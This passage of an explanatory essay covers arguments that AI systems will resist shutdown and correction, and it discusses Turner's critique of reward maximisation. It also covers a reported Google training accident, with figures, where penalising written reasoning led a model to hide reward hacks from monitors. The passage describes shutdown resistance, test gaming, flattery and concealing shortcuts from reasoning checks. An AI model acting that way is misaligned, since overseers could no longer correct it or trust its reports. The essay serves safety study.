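2. For almost any quantity, the system can get more of it by staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping people from changing its goal.
3. The system will therefore tend to do these things, whatever the quantity is.
4. Developers can't specify exactly what they want, so the system's goal will differ from theirs, and it will resist correction.

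Step 2 doesn't require the system to value power or survival for its own sake. Suppose a robot can end up in any of ten final situations, one of which is being switched off. If we know nothing about its goal, so that each situation is equally likely to be the one it values most, there is a 90% chance that it does best by staying on. With a hundred situations, the chance is 99%.

This calculation assumes that the robot's goal is equally likely to favour any of the outcomes, but developers don't choose goals at random, and they can reward a system for accepting shutdown. The calculation also assumes that the robot always takes the best action, however small the advantage. These assumptions are reasonable for AIXI, but whether they are reasonable for a trained network depends on what training does to it.

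### Systems that only partly maximise

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target", meaning that reward in most reinforcement learning is a tool for changing a network's weights. AIXI's formula makes it predict future rewards and choose the actions that bring the most. A language model's program contains no such formula. In ordinary use, the model receives no reward and acts on whatever tendencies training has strengthened.

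Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model might come to aim for working code, for passing the tests or for the reward itself. Or it might acquire good programming habits with no overall aim. All four kinds of model would earn the same reward as long as the tests were perfect and the model could not interfere with them. They would behave differently if they got access to the program that records their score, because only a model that aims for the reward has a reason to change that program.

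Turner's point weakens the inference from "developers trained this system with rewards" to "this system will seize control of its rewards". It doesn't show that trained systems are safe, because a network could acquire some other long-term goal, and step 2 of the argument would then apply to that goal. Developers can also build systems that are closer to AIXI, which explicitly search for plans with a high predicted reward.

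Partial maximisation is a matter of degree, and a small change in training can make a large difference. Suppose a pretrained model would resist being switched off once in a million times, and reinforcement learning accidentally gives resistance one more point of reward than compliance. Under the formula for training with a penalty of weight β for drifting from the pretrained model, the best policy resists about 0.015% of the time if β is 0.2 and 99.8% of the time if β is 0.05. Actual training might never get near this policy, because graders would rarely see any resistance to reward. Still, a system that mostly imitates people may not continue to do so under stronger pressure to maximise reward.

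Gardner and Baulin discuss critics who think language models have no goals apart from those in their prompts, and they call the appearance of agency an "agentic facade". Even if these critics are right, a model that gets its goal from a prompt can still make a harmful plan to achieve it, and developers increasingly give models long tasks with access to other computers.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a more general doubt in his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum, which physicists can define in one short equation, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is essential to biology, but biologists can't calculate it from a short list of an animal's traits, because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness. Treating people as agents with consistent goals works well in everyday life, as when we predict that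 a hungry person will look for food, but the same approach may fail badly for a much more intelligent agent.

Defenders of general theories reply that biologists use mathematics to study fitness. A theory of evolution can explain which changes are likely to spread, even though it can't predict the shape of a particular beetle. A theory of intelligence could likewise describe what all possible agents have in common and leave the details of each one to experiment. A simple goal can also require complicated methods. The schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices is short, but the fastest known methods are far more complicated.

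This reply saves the theory but confirms that it can't predict what a particular trained network will do, which is what safety researchers most need to know. For that, they have to study networks and how training changes them. One recent attempt is *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with contributors from OpenAI and Anthropic. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and tests the framework on several training setups. The paper says that qualitative arguments currently dominate discussion of this question.

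Training can reinforce a trait that nobody intended to reward. If answers that flatter the user average 0.8 points and other answers average 0.5, training will make flattery more common, whether or not the graders noticed it. Researchers can measure this effect without deciding whether the model really has goals.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google described an accident in October 2026 that shows how the return maximised in training can differ from what designers want. It involved written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this text a boon for safety researchers, who can check it for signs of bad behaviour that the final answer doesn't show.

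Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward by a shortcut its designers didn't intend. A model might, for instance, write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident in which a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

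| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought hacking was decreasing, although the solutions showed that it was increasing. If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, roughly a fourfold increase.

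A simple case shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose a solution earns 1 point for passing the tests. An honest attempt passes half the time, a shortcut passes 90% of the time, and the model loses half a point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| Behaviour | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 0.4 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning does not mention | 0.9 |

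The designers want the honest attempt. The penalty gives it a higher expected return than an open shortcut, but the hidden shortcut has the highest of all. Training strengthens whichever behaviour scores best, so the model can learn the hidden shortcut without forming a plan to deceive anyone.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the other run. The evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking is weaker, since a model may find more shortcuts as training goes on even without the penalty. All these measurements come from small-scale analysis of a run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

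Some models may also be better than others at controlling what they write. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

Theories of expected return explain the accident well, since they predict that training will favour a hidden shortcut if it scores best. Google couldn't have used them to learn in advance that its grader was reading the wrong text, or how quickly the model would change. The accident also doesn't show that the model wanted reward, because the same results would appear if training had only changed the model's writing habits.

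Training with rewards does not inevitably lead to cheating, either. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This progress is encouraging if testers inspect the solutions themselves, because a test that relied on models to mention their shortcuts would have shown an improvement in Google's run too.
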